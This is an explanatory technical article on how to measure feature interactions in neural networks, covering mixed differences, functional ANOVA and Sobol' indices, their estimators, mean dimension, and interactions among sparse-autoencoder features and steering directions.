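# Measuring how much of a neural network's response comes from interactions between features

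## What an interaction is, and what it means to be sensitive to one

A trained neural network is a function that takes in numbers, which may encode the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table, and returns a number, such as the probability that a film review is favourable. The inputs are called features, and much of the research on explaining networks is about how strongly the output responds to each one. This has a simple answer only if a feature has the same effect regardless of the others, which is often not the case. In a film review, for example, the word "bad" is usually criticism, but after "not" it becomes part of mild praise. When the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, the two features interact. Several measures, some from statistics and some made for neural networks, divide a network's response into the part that features produce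 individually and the part that they produce only in combination.

A network's answer can depend on whether it has learned an interaction. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, gave two sentiment networks the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence. "Not" and "bad" jointly pushed its output upwards, although "bad" is a negative word. A convolutional network trained from scratch rated the sentence negative with 97.6% confidence. It had mostly learned negative pairs, such as "movie" with "bad".

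### Additive functions and the mixed difference

A function f of n features is additive if it can be written as f = c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ), where c is a constant and each gᵢ can be any function of the single feature xᵢ. An interaction is any part of f that cannot be written this way. Its order is the number of features it involves, so an interaction between two features has order 2.

One can also ask about a single pair. By the definition that Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, use, x₁ and x₂ do not interact if f is the sum of two functions, one that does not involve x₁ and one that does not involve x₂. In that case f is additive in the pair. To test for this, hold all other features fixed, choose two values a and a′ for x₁ and two values b and b′ for x₂, and compute the mixed difference:

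f(a′, b′) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a, b)

This is f with both features changed, minus f with only the first changed, minus f with only the second changed, plus f with neither changed. If f is additive in the pair, each of its terms lacks x₁ or x₂, so the term's values cancel in pairs and the total is zero. Conversely, if every mixed difference is zero, then f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, b) + f(a, x₂) − f(a, b) for fixed reference values a and b. The first term does not involve x₂, and the other two do not involve x₁. So f is additive in two features exactly when every mixed difference of those features is zero.

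For two features not to interact, their mixed difference must be zero at every setting of the other features, not just on average. In the product x₁x₂x₃, where each feature is +1 or −1, the mixed difference of x₁ and x₂ is 4 when x₃ is +1 and −4 when x₃ is −1. These values average to zero, but x₁ and x₂ still interact, through an interaction of order 3.

### A running example, and XOR

Let f = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The function has four possible inputs.

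| x₁ | x₂ | f | 2x₁ + x₂ | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 | +1 |

Starting from the bottom row, the mixed difference is 4 − 0 − (−2) + (−2) = 4. It is also the difference between the effects of raising x₁ at the two values of x₂. Raising x₁ from −1 to +1 adds 6 to the output when x₂ is +1 but only 2 when x₂ is −1. Similarly, raising x₂ from −1 to +1 adds 4 when x₁ is +1 and 0 when x₁ is −1.

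The main effect of a feature is the part of the response that depends on that feature alone, after averaging over the others. Averaging f over x₂ gives the main effect of x₁, which is 2x₁, and averaging over x₁ gives the main effect of x₂, which is x₂. The remainder, x₁x₂, is the interaction. The main effects match the terms in the formula only because x₁ and x₂ both average zero. If x₂ were +1 nine times in ten, its average would be 0.8 and the main effect of x₁ would be 2.8x₁, but the mixed difference would still be 4.

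The function XOR ("exclusive or") of two on/off features is an extreme case, with no main effects. It is 1 if exactly one feature is on and 0 otherwise. Fixing either feature on or off leaves the average output at ½, so neither has an effect on average, although flipping either one always changes the output. The mixed difference is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. If on and off are written as +1 and −1, for the output as well, XOR is −x₁x₂, so the last column of the table is XOR with its sign reversed.

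Janizek and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that computes XOR. This method scores each feature by adding up the output's gradient along a straight path from a baseline input, which here has both features off, to the input being explained. The features received the same scores when both were on as when both were off. The output is near zero for both inputs, but when both features are on, this is because two effects cancel rather than because there are none.

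An interaction close to XOR can occur in ordinary-looking data. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar and colleagues (2020) simulated an outcome in which the slope on a feature X₂ is −6 when another feature X₃ is negative and +6 otherwise, with both signs of X₃ equally likely. The two slopes nearly cancel on average, so a plot of the average effect of X₂ is almost flat.

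### Changing one feature at a time

In the simplest sense, sensitivity is how much the output changes when one feature changes. The most common way to measure it is to start from a base case, change one feature, record the change in the output, restore the feature and move on to the next. In the running example, with (+1, +1) as the base case, changing x₁ lowers the output by 6 and changing x₂ lowers it by 4. The main effect of x₁ accounts for 4 of the 6, and the interaction accounts for the other 2 because x₁x₂ drops from +1 to −1. The measured sensitivity therefore includes the interaction.

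The number 6 does not show this, however. The additive function g = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 has the same value as f at the base case and changes by the same amount when either input is changed alone. The functions differ only at (−1, −1), where f is −2 and g is −6, and a one-at-a-time analysis never evaluates that point. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli and colleagues (2017) note that moving from the centre of a cube along a single axis can reach a face but never a corner. They also explain that the method is appealing because any change in the output must come from the one factor that moved. That is true, but the size of the change also depends on the base case. The review *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) faults one-at-a-time methods for failing to account for joint effects. This is right if "account for" means "separate out", because the measured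 changes include joint effects without identifying them.

The remedy is to vary features in combination. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, trace this approach to the nineteenth-century agricultural experiments of John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert at Rothamsted. Those experiments used factorial designs, which include observations at all combinations of the factors. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that only such designs give information about interactions.

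### Correlation, curvature and group importance

Features can interact without being correlated, because correlation describes the inputs and interaction describes the function. In the running example, x₁ and x₂ are independent and still interact. In 2x₁ + x₂ they do not interact, however strongly they are correlated. Correlation does make interactions harder to establish. If x₁ and x₂ always had the same value, f would equal 3x₁ + 1 on every observed input. Correlation can also lead a model to learn interactions that the real relationship lacks. Friedman and Popescu point out that even a highly accurate model may approximate a curved effect of one variable by combining it with others that are highly correlated with it. For example, x₁x₂ is close to x₁² when x₁ and x₂ nearly coincide. Finally, a mixed difference may require combinations of values that hardly occur in the data, and Molnar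 and colleagues warn that a model's output is very uncertain there.

A curved effect of one feature is not an interaction either. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) uses the test model Y = X₁² + X₂X₃ + X₄, in which X₁ has a curved effect and X₂ and X₃ interact. The effect of raising X₁ depends only on where X₁ starts, whereas the effect of raising X₂ depends on X₃. Some methods cannot distinguish the two, such as the elementary effects method described in *Mathematical modeling and sensitivity analysis of hypoxia-activated drugs* (2025). This method changes one feature at a time from many starting points and takes the standard deviation of the results. A large standard deviation means that the feature has a curved effect or interacts with another feature.

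Curvature creates interactions when it applies to a sum of features. If each feature is either +1 or −1, the function max(0, x₁ + x₂) is 2 when both are +1 and 0 otherwise, so its mixed difference is 2. Neural networks consist largely of units of this kind, and Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) base a detection method on this fact in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*. In a feedforward network, features can interact only if their paths meet at a hidden unit, because the final weighted sum is additive.

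The joint importance of a group of features is the effect of perturbing them all at once. It differs from their interaction because it also includes their main effects. Changing both features of 2x₁ + x₂ from −1 to +1 raises the output by 6 with no interaction. Turning on both features of XOR leaves the output unchanged, even though XOR is purely an interaction. Subtracting the separate effects from the joint effect gives the interaction, which is the mixed difference.

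### Features inside a network

Features can also be internal to the network. At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long vector of numbers, its activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model trained to rewrite this vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is an SAE feature, with a fixed direction dᵢ and, on each token, a strength zᵢ that is usually zero. The feature contributes zᵢdᵢ to the activation. Many SAE features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as harmful requests, but Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, stress that they are learned approximations, not components of the model. In the SAE literature, "feature sensitivity" can also mean how reliably a feature fires on texts similar to those that activate it.

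The dictionary can differ from one training run to the next. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied models where extremely large activations put most of the variance along one direction. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, though handling that direction separately removed most of the mismatch. An interaction between two SAE features therefore depends on the particular dictionary as well as the model.

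SAE features add up in the activation by construction, but their effects on the output need not add up, because later layers are nonlinear. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) found departures from additivity in every setting they tried, though many were small. The mixed difference applies to features just as it does to inputs if each feature's contribution is either kept or removed.

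### Scores and steering both assume that effects add up

Many explanation methods give each feature a single score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists completeness among the properties of such methods, which means that the scores sum to the prediction minus the prediction at a baseline. Scores can be complete and still hide an interaction. In the running example, the prediction at the input (+1, +1) is 6 higher than at the baseline (−1, −1). Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all the orders in which one could change the features, give x₁ a score of 4 and x₂ a score of 2, which sum to 6 as completeness requires. But changing x₁ alone from the baseline adds only 2, and changing x₂ alone adds nothing. The remaining 4 comes from the interaction, and the Shapley values split it equally between the two features. *Beyond feature attribution*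 (2026) warns that a user may conclude from such scores that the model evaluates each feature independently.

Interactions also make some exact explanations harder to compute. One such explanation is the smallest set of input features that provably suffices to determine a network's prediction. This set is easier to find for networks that exclude interactions altogether, but *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) proves that finding it requires exponential time in the worst case when a network allows interactions, even of constant order.

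Steering also relies on additivity. It pushes a model towards some behaviour by adding a direction, from an SAE or another source, to the activation while the model runs. People who add several directions at once expect to get all of their effects. The evidence is mixed. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that combining directions works reliably for language, jailbreaking and conciseness, given the right layer and strength for each direction. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) combined pairs of writing-style directions, after removing the overlap between directions that shared a layer. They found that styles came through less strongly than under a single direction, by 15.7 points out of 100 in one model and 28.5 in another.

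Not every such failure is an interaction. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) show that some steering directions are much longer than others and that some, such as those for a concise and an expert tone, point partly in opposite directions. Opposed directions partly cancel when added, even in a perfectly linear network. The drop that Subbiah and colleagues report is not a mixed difference either, because it only compares steering with two directions to steering with one. The second direction might weaken the first style whether or not the first direction is present. Ruling that out also requires the score for the first style with neither direction and with the second alone.

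## Splitting output variance into single-feature and interaction parts

A mixed difference compares a function's values at four points, and its value can change with the choice of points. To summarise the whole function in one number, we have to average over a chosen distribution of inputs, called the reference distribution. The functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, does this for the output's variance, the average squared distance of the output from its mean. It writes the function as a sum of terms, one for each subset of the features. If the features are independent under the reference distribution, the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the output, so we can calculate the fraction that comes from terms with two or more features.

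In *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, Hoyt and Owen (2020) trace the decomposition to Wassily Hoeffding, who published it in 1948, and to Ilya Sobol', who proposed it in 1969 for numerical integration. A 1981 paper by Bradley Efron and Charles Stein made it well known in statistics.

### From the mean to the interactions

The construction starts with the mean output, f₀ = E[f]. Next comes a main effect for each feature. Hold x₁ at some value, average the output over all the other features, and subtract the mean:

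f₁(x₁) = E[f | x₁] − f₀

For a pair, hold both features, average over the rest, and subtract everything that earlier terms already cover:

f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = E[f | x₁, x₂] − f₁(x₁) − f₂(x₂) − f₀

The term for a triple is computed the same way, but by subtracting three pair terms, three main effects and the mean. In general, the term for a set of features is the average of f with those features held fixed, minus the terms for all smaller subsets of that set. The term for all d features is the remainder, so the 2ᵈ terms sum to f exactly.

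In the running example, f = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the four outputs are 4, 0, −2 and −2. Their mean is 0, and the main effects are 2x₁ and x₂, as before. At (+1, +1), subtracting the main effects and the mean from the output gives a pair term of 4 − 2 − 1 − 0 = 1, which equals x₁x₂ at that point.

Functional ANOVA introduces no unnecessary terms. *Neural-ANOVA* (Limmer, Udluft and Otte, 2024) gives the example of the function 2x₁, which can also be written as (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂). Its functional ANOVA has no x₂ term.

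### Why the variances add up

When the features are independent, every term except the mean averages to zero over any one of its features, whatever values the others have. A main effect averages to zero because its definition subtracts the mean. For the pair term, we hold x₁ fixed and average over x₂. Then E[f | x₁, x₂] becomes E[f | x₁], which equals f₁(x₁) + f₀ and cancels the f₁(x₁) and f₀ that the pair term subtracts. The remaining part, f₂(x₂), averages to zero. This last step requires independence, because otherwise fixing x₁ could change the distribution of x₂ and give f₂ a nonzero average.

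For any two different terms, at least one feature appears in one but not the other. When their product is averaged over that feature, the term without it stays constant and the term with it averages to zero, so the whole product averages to zero. In the example, 2x₁ times x₁x₂ is 2x₂, whose mean is 0. Terms with this property are orthogonal and have no covariance, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. In the example, that gives 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, which is also the mean of the squared outputs, (16 + 0 + 4 + 4)/4. When features are dependent, the terms generally covary, so their variances no longer add up to the total.

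### First-order, closed and total indices

According to *Ilya M. Sobol’ (1926–2025)* (Razavi, Panigrahi and Abbasnezhad, 2026), the question behind Sobol's work was how much of the uncertainty in a model's output each uncertain input causes. Sobol' indices measure this as fractions of the output variance.

The first-order index Sᵢ is the variance of the main effect of xᵢ divided by the variance of f. The closed index of a set of features is the fraction of the variance that one could predict from those features alone. It adds up the shares from their main effects and their interactions with each other. For the pair in the running example, the closed index is 1, and subtracting the two first-order indices leaves 1/6 for the interaction.

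The total index Tᵢ, which Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli introduced in 1996, adds up every term that involves xᵢ. For three features, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) gives T₁ = S₁ + S₁₂ + S₁₃ + S₁₂₃, where each S is the fraction of output variance from the term for the features in its subscript. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) describes the total index as the variance expected to remain after learning every feature except xᵢ, divided by the output variance.

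The interaction share is the fraction of output variance that comes from terms that involve two or more features. Since the fractions for all terms sum to 1, it equals 1 minus the sum of the first-order indices.

| Feature | First-order index | Total index | Total minus first-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| x₂ | 1/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| Sum | 5/6 | 7/6 | 2/6 |

The interaction share here is 1 − 5/6 = 1/6. For XOR it is 1, because both first-order indices are zero.

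The last column gives the fraction of variance that comes from each feature's interactions with all the other features together (*Interpretable machine learning of halo gas density profiles*, 2025). A gap of zero means that the feature acts additively. The gaps do not sum to the interaction share, because each interaction term counts once for every feature in it. Here the term x₁x₂ counts toward the gaps of both x₁ and x₂, so the gaps sum to 2/6, twice the interaction share. A term of order 3 would count three times, so the sum of the gaps is always at least twice the interaction share, and exactly twice only when all interactions are between pairs. For the same reason, the total indices sum to more than 1 unless the function is additive. Their sum, 7/6 here, is the mean dimension.

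The gaps also don't identify which other features a feature interacts with. If four independent features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, every first-order index is 0 and every total index is ½ for both x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. Telling the two functions apart requires the closed indices of pairs.

### Binary features and the Fourier expansion

If each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the decomposition becomes a polynomial. A term that averages to zero over xᵢ must take opposite values at xᵢ = +1 and xᵢ = −1, so it is proportional to xᵢ. Applying this to every feature in a term leaves only a number times a product of features:

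f = c₀ + Σ cᵢxᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

This is the Fourier (or Walsh) expansion, which *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024) uses in this form. Each coefficient is the average, over all inputs, of f times the corresponding product of features. Each product has mean 0 and its square is always 1, so the variance of a term is its squared coefficient. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) derives the same result from Parseval's identity, in which the squared coefficients sum to the mean of f².

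The running example already has this form, with coefficients 0, 2, 1 and 1. Squaring the last three gives the variances 4, 1 and 1. The function AND, which is +1 when both features are +1 and −1 otherwise, has the coefficients −½, ½, ½ and ½, according to *WARP Logic Neural Networks* (2026). The constant adds no variance and the other three terms add ¼ each, so the total variance is ¾ and the interaction share is one third.

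The pair coefficient is also a quarter of the average mixed difference. In the running example, the mixed difference is 4 and the coefficient is 1. The decomposition also separates interactions of different orders. In x₁x₂x₃, for example, the mixed difference of x₁ and x₂ averages to zero, so the pair coefficient is zero and all the variance is in the third-order term.

The functional ANOVA is the counterpart of this expansion for independent features with any distribution. Theoretical computer scientists call it the Efron–Stein decomposition, and *Satisfiability of Ordering CSPs Above Average* (2015) presents it as a generalisation of the Fourier expansion. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) extends the expansion to categorical features, including dependent ones, although the coefficients are then not always unique.

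### Estimating the indices by running the network

With many features, there are too many terms to compute them all. Hoyt and Owen studied a network that classifies images of 784 pixels, and those pixels have more than 10²³⁶ subsets. Computing the first-order and total indices, however, does not require the individual terms.

To estimate a total index, draw an input x from the reference distribution and run the network. Then draw a new value for xᵢ alone and run it again. Terms without xᵢ have the same value in both runs and cancel in the difference. Two independent draws of any quantity differ, in mean square, by twice its variance, so

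Tᵢ = E[(f(x) − f(x with xᵢ redrawn))²] / (2 Var f)

This is Michiel Jansen's 1999 formula. In the running example, redrawing x₁ gives the same value half the time. Otherwise the output changes by 6 if x₂ is +1 and by 2 if x₂ is −1. The mean squared change is ½ × (36 + 4)/2 = 10. Dividing by twice the output variance, 2 × 6, gives 5/6, as in the table.

Unlike a one-at-a-time analysis, the formula averages over random base cases, so the result includes the full effect of interactions. Separating the interactions from the main effect also requires a first-order index.

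The pick-freeze method estimates that index by doing the reverse: it keeps xᵢ and redraws everything else. The two inputs then have only xᵢ in common, so their outputs vary together only through its main effect:

Sᵢ = (E[f(x) · f(x with all but xᵢ redrawn)] − f₀²) / Var f

In the running example, the two outputs share x₁ and are otherwise independent. For a given x₁, each averages 2x₁, so their product averages (2x₁)². Averaged over x₁, this is 4, which gives S₁ = 4/6. Sobol' published this identity in 1993. *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty* (2025) uses a common variant that also runs the network on the complete second draw and subtracts that output inside the average, so it needs no separate estimate of the mean.

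The same set of runs can be used to estimate both indices. Tables A and B each contain N random inputs. For each feature xᵢ, another table is a copy of B with the xᵢ column replaced by the one from A. This table shares only xᵢ with A, as a first-order index requires, and differs from B only in xᵢ, as a total index requires. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) estimates both indices from squared differences between such tables. With d features there are d + 2 tables, so the method requires N(d + 2) runs.

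The total indices alone can be estimated with N(d + 1) runs, on N base inputs and d changed versions of each. A method called winding stairs changes one feature after another without going back to the base input, and takes Nd + 1 runs. Hoyt and Owen compared such methods using N = 100,000. At that sample size, N(d + 1) is 78.5 million runs for 784 pixels. Estimating the closed index of every pair takes many more runs, because there are 306,936 pairs and each needs its own table.

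The two formulas also behave differently on a finite sample. Jansen's formula averages squares, so it never gives a negative total index, and it gives exactly zero for a feature the network ignores. *Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) recommends it for these reasons and for its statistical efficiency. The pick-freeze formula can return a negative first-order index by chance, and an interaction share computed from d such estimates combines all their errors.

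Hoyt and Owen compared the first-order and total indices of each pixel, without dividing them by the output variance. Their network recognises handwritten digits with 98.5% accuracy. They drew each pixel independently from the values it takes in images of a 0, and measured the network's probability for the digit 0. The gap between the two indices was largest in a patch just left of the centre, which they think helps to distinguish 0s from 2s and 8s. Pixels drawn independently do not form realistic digits, so the result applies to the network's behaviour on unusual images.

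Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, apply Jansen's formula to components inside language models. They replace an attention or feedforward block's output at the last token of one prompt with the same block's output on a similar prompt, and measure the squared change in the model's preference for the correct answer. A true total index cannot exceed 1, so they treat an estimate above 1 as a warning that the swap may have put the model in an unnatural state, and they do not interpret the result for that block. They also replace the block's output with zero. On a factual-recall task in GPT-2 small, swapping the first feedforward block's output gave an index 2.31 times as large as zeroing it did.

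The version with zeros is not a total index even under ideal conditions. If f = x₁ and x₁ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, replacing x₁ with 0 gives ½, but the total index is 1. Guo and colleagues also estimate no first-order indices, so their figures combine main effects with interactions between blocks.

### Estimates from existing data

Resampling requires control over the inputs, but sometimes only a table of past inputs and outputs is available. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) estimates a first-order index from such a table by sorting the rows by xᵢ and multiplying each output by the next one. Neighbouring rows have almost the same xᵢ but unrelated values of the other features, so each pair of neighbours approximates a pick-freeze pair.

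Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Conditional Mean Independence, Global Sensitivity Analysis, and Variable Screening*, replace sorting with a nearest-neighbour search, which also works for several features at once. For a pair, this gives the closed index, and subtracting the two first-order indices leaves the interaction. The method becomes less accurate as the set of features grows. With n rows of data, their bound on the error shrinks roughly as 1/√n for one or two features, but only as about n^(−1/k) for k features when k is at least 3. At that rate, halving the error for ten features takes about a thousand times as much data. Total indices are hard to obtain this way because Tᵢ is 1 minus the closed index of all the other features.

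Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, divide the range of xᵢ into bins instead. They average the output's variance within the bins, divide by the overall variance and subtract the result from 1. The number of runs does not depend on the number of features. But if the main effect varies within a bin, the method counts that variation as unexplained. With bins of equal probability and a normally distributed feature, this made one first-order index clearly too low even with 100,000 samples. Underestimating a first-order index makes the interaction share too high.

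Noise can instead lower the estimated interaction share when there are many features. Portone and colleagues tested the method on a function of 1,000 features whose true first-order indices sum to 0.35. With 1,000 samples, the positive estimates summed to 4.37, which would make the interaction share −3.37. They therefore keep only estimates that exceed four times the noise level. The retained indices summed to 0.18 with 1,000 samples and 0.29 with 100,000, giving interaction shares of 0.82 and 0.71, compared with the true value of 0.65.

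Portone and colleagues then applied the method to a network's weights. Analog chips store each weight with a small random error, and they wanted to find the weights whose errors matter most. One network classifies small colour photographs and has 174,128 weights. In simulation, the errors lowered its average accuracy from 88.9% to about 68%. Using 750,000 samples, they retained 1,205 weights, whose first-order indices for accuracy sum to 0.28. They consider substantial interactions likely, which is plausible for such a network, but the remaining 0.72 is not an estimate of the interaction share because it also includes any main effects of the 172,923 discarded weights. If those weights had an average index of just 0.000004, less than a tenth of the cut-off, their main effects would account for nearly all of the 0.72.

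### Estimates from a surrogate model

Another approach is to fit a surrogate, which is a simpler model whose indices we can calculate exactly. Polynomial chaos expansion uses polynomials that are orthogonal under the reference distribution, so the variance of each term is its squared coefficient times a scaling factor, as in the Fourier expansion. The difficulty is the number of polynomials, which exceeds 96 million for 100 features and degrees up to 5.

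In *Deep Polynomial Chaos Expansion*, Exenberger, Ranftl and Peharz (2025) avoid listing every term by arranging small expansions in a network of sums and products. They trained this model on 10,000 samples of a 100-feature function with known indices, and the model's indices closely matched them. They also trained an ordinary neural network on the function and estimated its indices by resampling, with 10⁸ samples. These estimates were less accurate, especially for first-order indices, and took hours instead of less than a second. They were compared with the indices of the original function, so some of the error may come from how well the ordinary network learned the function rather than from the resampling.

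Limmer and colleagues obtain the terms from a neural network. They train it so that its mixed partial derivative, taken once with respect to each feature, matches the data. The network is then an integral of the fitted function, so averaging that function over a feature only requires evaluating the network at the ends of the feature's range. They found this practical for up to about ten features. On the Ishigami function, sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁, they estimated that the interaction between x₁ and x₃ accounts for 0.256 of the output variance, against a true value of 0.244. The feature x₃ has a first-order index of zero, so all its influence comes from that interaction.

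When there are only a few features, a surrogate can give the whole decomposition, even for a large network. Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, studied an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters that detects defects in welds. Their features were three changes to a single photograph: brightness, rotation by up to 30 degrees either way, and tilt by up to 20 degrees. They ran the network on 1,000 random combinations of these changes and fitted polynomials of degree up to 4 to the log-odds of the predicted probability.

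| Feature | First-order index | Total index | Total minus first-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.171 | 0.424 | 0.253 |
| Rotation | 0.110 | 0.297 | 0.187 |
| Tilt | 0.370 | 0.689 | 0.319 |

The total indices follow from the interaction terms that Bahr and colleagues report: 0.162 for brightness and tilt, 0.096 for rotation and tilt, 0.03 for brightness and rotation, and 0.061 for all three. These terms add up to an interaction share of 0.349. The gaps in the last column sum to 0.759, more than twice that share, because they count each pair's term twice and the three-way term three times.

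These figures describe the polynomial, which differed from the network by a relative error of 0.057, and they apply to one photograph. Bahr and colleagues also tested a classifier that checks brand emblems in BMW's factories, using 100 real photographs taken at different rotations and light levels. In that test, the interaction between brightness and rotation accounted for 0.403 of the variance, more than either main effect.

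## Total sensitivity and the average order of interactions

The sum of a network's total indices is the average order of the terms in its variance decomposition, weighted by their variance. Computing this sum requires only one index per feature, so researchers have measured it on networks with hundreds or thousands of inputs.

### Counting each term once per feature

Let V_S be the variance of the term for a set S of features, and |S| the number of features in S. The unnormalised total index of xᵢ, which is the total index before division by the output variance, is the sum of V_S over all sets that contain xᵢ. When we add up these indices over all features, each V_S appears |S| times:

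Σᵢ (Tᵢ · Var f) = Σ |S| V_S

This quantity is the total sensitivity. Hoyt and Owen credit the identity to a 2006 paper by Liu and Owen. For d features, the right-hand side has 2ᵈ − 1 variances, but the left-hand side has only d indices, which Jansen's formula estimates.

Dividing total sensitivity by the output variance gives the mean dimension. This is the average order of the interactions, weighted by the fractions V_S / Var f, which sum to 1. It ranges from 1, for an additive function, to d, for a function consisting of a single interaction among all d features. In the running example, the variances 4, 1 and 1 give a total sensitivity of 4 + 1 + 2 × 1 = 7 and a mean dimension of 7/6. Doubling the output would quadruple the total sensitivity but leave the mean dimension unchanged.

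### Three measures of the interaction part

We can measure the interaction part of a function by its share of the variance, its share of the total sensitivity, or the amount by which the mean dimension exceeds 1.

| Function | Interaction share of variance | Interaction share of total sensitivity | Mean dimension minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ | 1/6 | 2/7 | 1/6 |
| 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2/7 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
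| x₁x₂…xₙ (parity) | 1 | 1 | n − 1 |

In the second row, the variances are 4, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 7. The total sensitivity is 4 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 10, and 5 of the 10 comes from interactions.

The share of total sensitivity has a direct interpretation. Pick a feature at random, redraw it and square the change in the output. The share is the fraction of the average squared change that comes from interactions. It is never smaller than the share of variance, because interactions count at least twice in total sensitivity and main effects count once. Main effects contribute the same amount to both totals, and the total sensitivity is the variance times the mean dimension, so

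share of sensitivity = 1 − (1 − share of variance) / (mean dimension)

For the running example, this gives 1 − (5/6)/(7/6) = 2/7.

Mean dimension minus 1 weights each term's share of variance by the term's order minus 1 and adds the results. It equals the interaction share of variance only when all interactions are between pairs. Otherwise it is larger, and it can exceed 1, so it is not itself a share.

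The mean dimension alone does not determine either share. A function made up entirely of pair interactions has a mean dimension of 2, and so does one with half its variance in main effects and half in three-way interactions, but their interaction shares are 1 and ½. The mean also does not show whether the middle orders are weak. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of network represent low-order and high-order interactions strongly and those in between weakly. Its "order" is the number of other features present when one measures the interaction of a pair, so its results do not translate directly into the orders used here.

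### Reusing runs can make the estimate worse

Hoyt and Owen compared winding stairs and the radial design, both described earlier, with a naive design that draws N new base inputs for every feature. The radial design uses the same N base inputs throughout and changes each feature separately. The naive design takes 2Nd runs, about twice as many as either of the other two.

Reusing runs saves computation but correlates the errors in the index estimates. If the output at a radial base input is extreme, it can inflate all d of the squared differences that use it. Total sensitivity is the sum of the d indices, so these errors accumulate. Even weak correlations matter when there are many features.

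Whether the naive or radial design is more efficient depends on the function. For an additive function, the two are equally accurate at the same N, so nearly half of the naive design's runs are unnecessary. The product of d independent standard normal features, which has mean dimension d, is much harder to estimate. With ten features, the variance of the radial estimate is about seven times that of the naive estimate, which far outweighs the reduction in runs. In winding stairs, successive changes to the same feature share a value. This raises the variance of the estimate even for additive functions, by about 50% if the main effects are normally distributed. Restarting from a new input after each round of changes removes this problem and increases the number of runs only from Nd + 1 to N(d + 1).

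On their digit classifier, winding stairs with restarts was more accurate than the radial design in every comparison. The correlated errors are a drawback only when estimating the sum of the indices. Ranking features means comparing their indices, so shared errors tend to cancel.

### A digit classifier before and after its last step

The digit classifier computes ten scores, one per digit. A final step called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Hoyt and Owen measured the mean dimension of every score and probability under 13 distributions of independent pixels. One distribution used only black and white pixels, and another used random greys. The rest drew each pixel from the values it takes in real images, either of all digits or of a single digit.

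The scores all had mean dimensions between 1.35 and 1.92, and the probabilities had higher ones. When the pixels came from images of the digit whose probability was being computed, the mean dimension was between 2.88 and 4.20. Most other combinations gave higher values, up to 36.12. Hoyt and Owen attribute the increase to the exponential in softmax, which turns sums into products.

For the digit 1, the estimated mean dimension was 936 with black and white pixels and 4,109 with random greys. Both estimates are impossible because the mean dimension cannot exceed the number of pixels, 784. The probability of a 1 hardly varies on such images, so the calculation divides by a tiny variance.

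### Does a mean dimension near 1 rule out important interactions?

Hoyt and Owen conclude from the results for the scores that the network cannot have any meaningfully large interactions among 100 or more pixels. If the size of an interaction is measured by its variance, this follows from the definition of mean dimension. A term of order k adds k − 1 times its share of the variance to the mean dimension minus 1, so terms of order k or higher can hold at most (mean dimension − 1)/(k − 1) of the variance. For a mean dimension of 1.92 and k = 100, this bound is less than 1%.

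With k = 2, the same bound implies that the interaction share of variance is at most the mean dimension minus 1. For the lowest mean dimension, 1.35, the share is at most 0.35. It could be as low as 0.0004 if all the interaction variance were in the single term that involves all 784 pixels.

A mean dimension near 1 therefore rules out a large interaction share of variance, but an interaction can matter without contributing much variance. Suppose x₀ and 20 other features are each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the output is x₀, plus 5 if all 20 other features are +1. The added 5 is larger than the change of 2 from flipping x₀, but all 20 features are +1 in only about one in a million inputs, so the mean dimension is 1.0002. A random sample of 100,000 inputs has only a 9% chance of including such an input.

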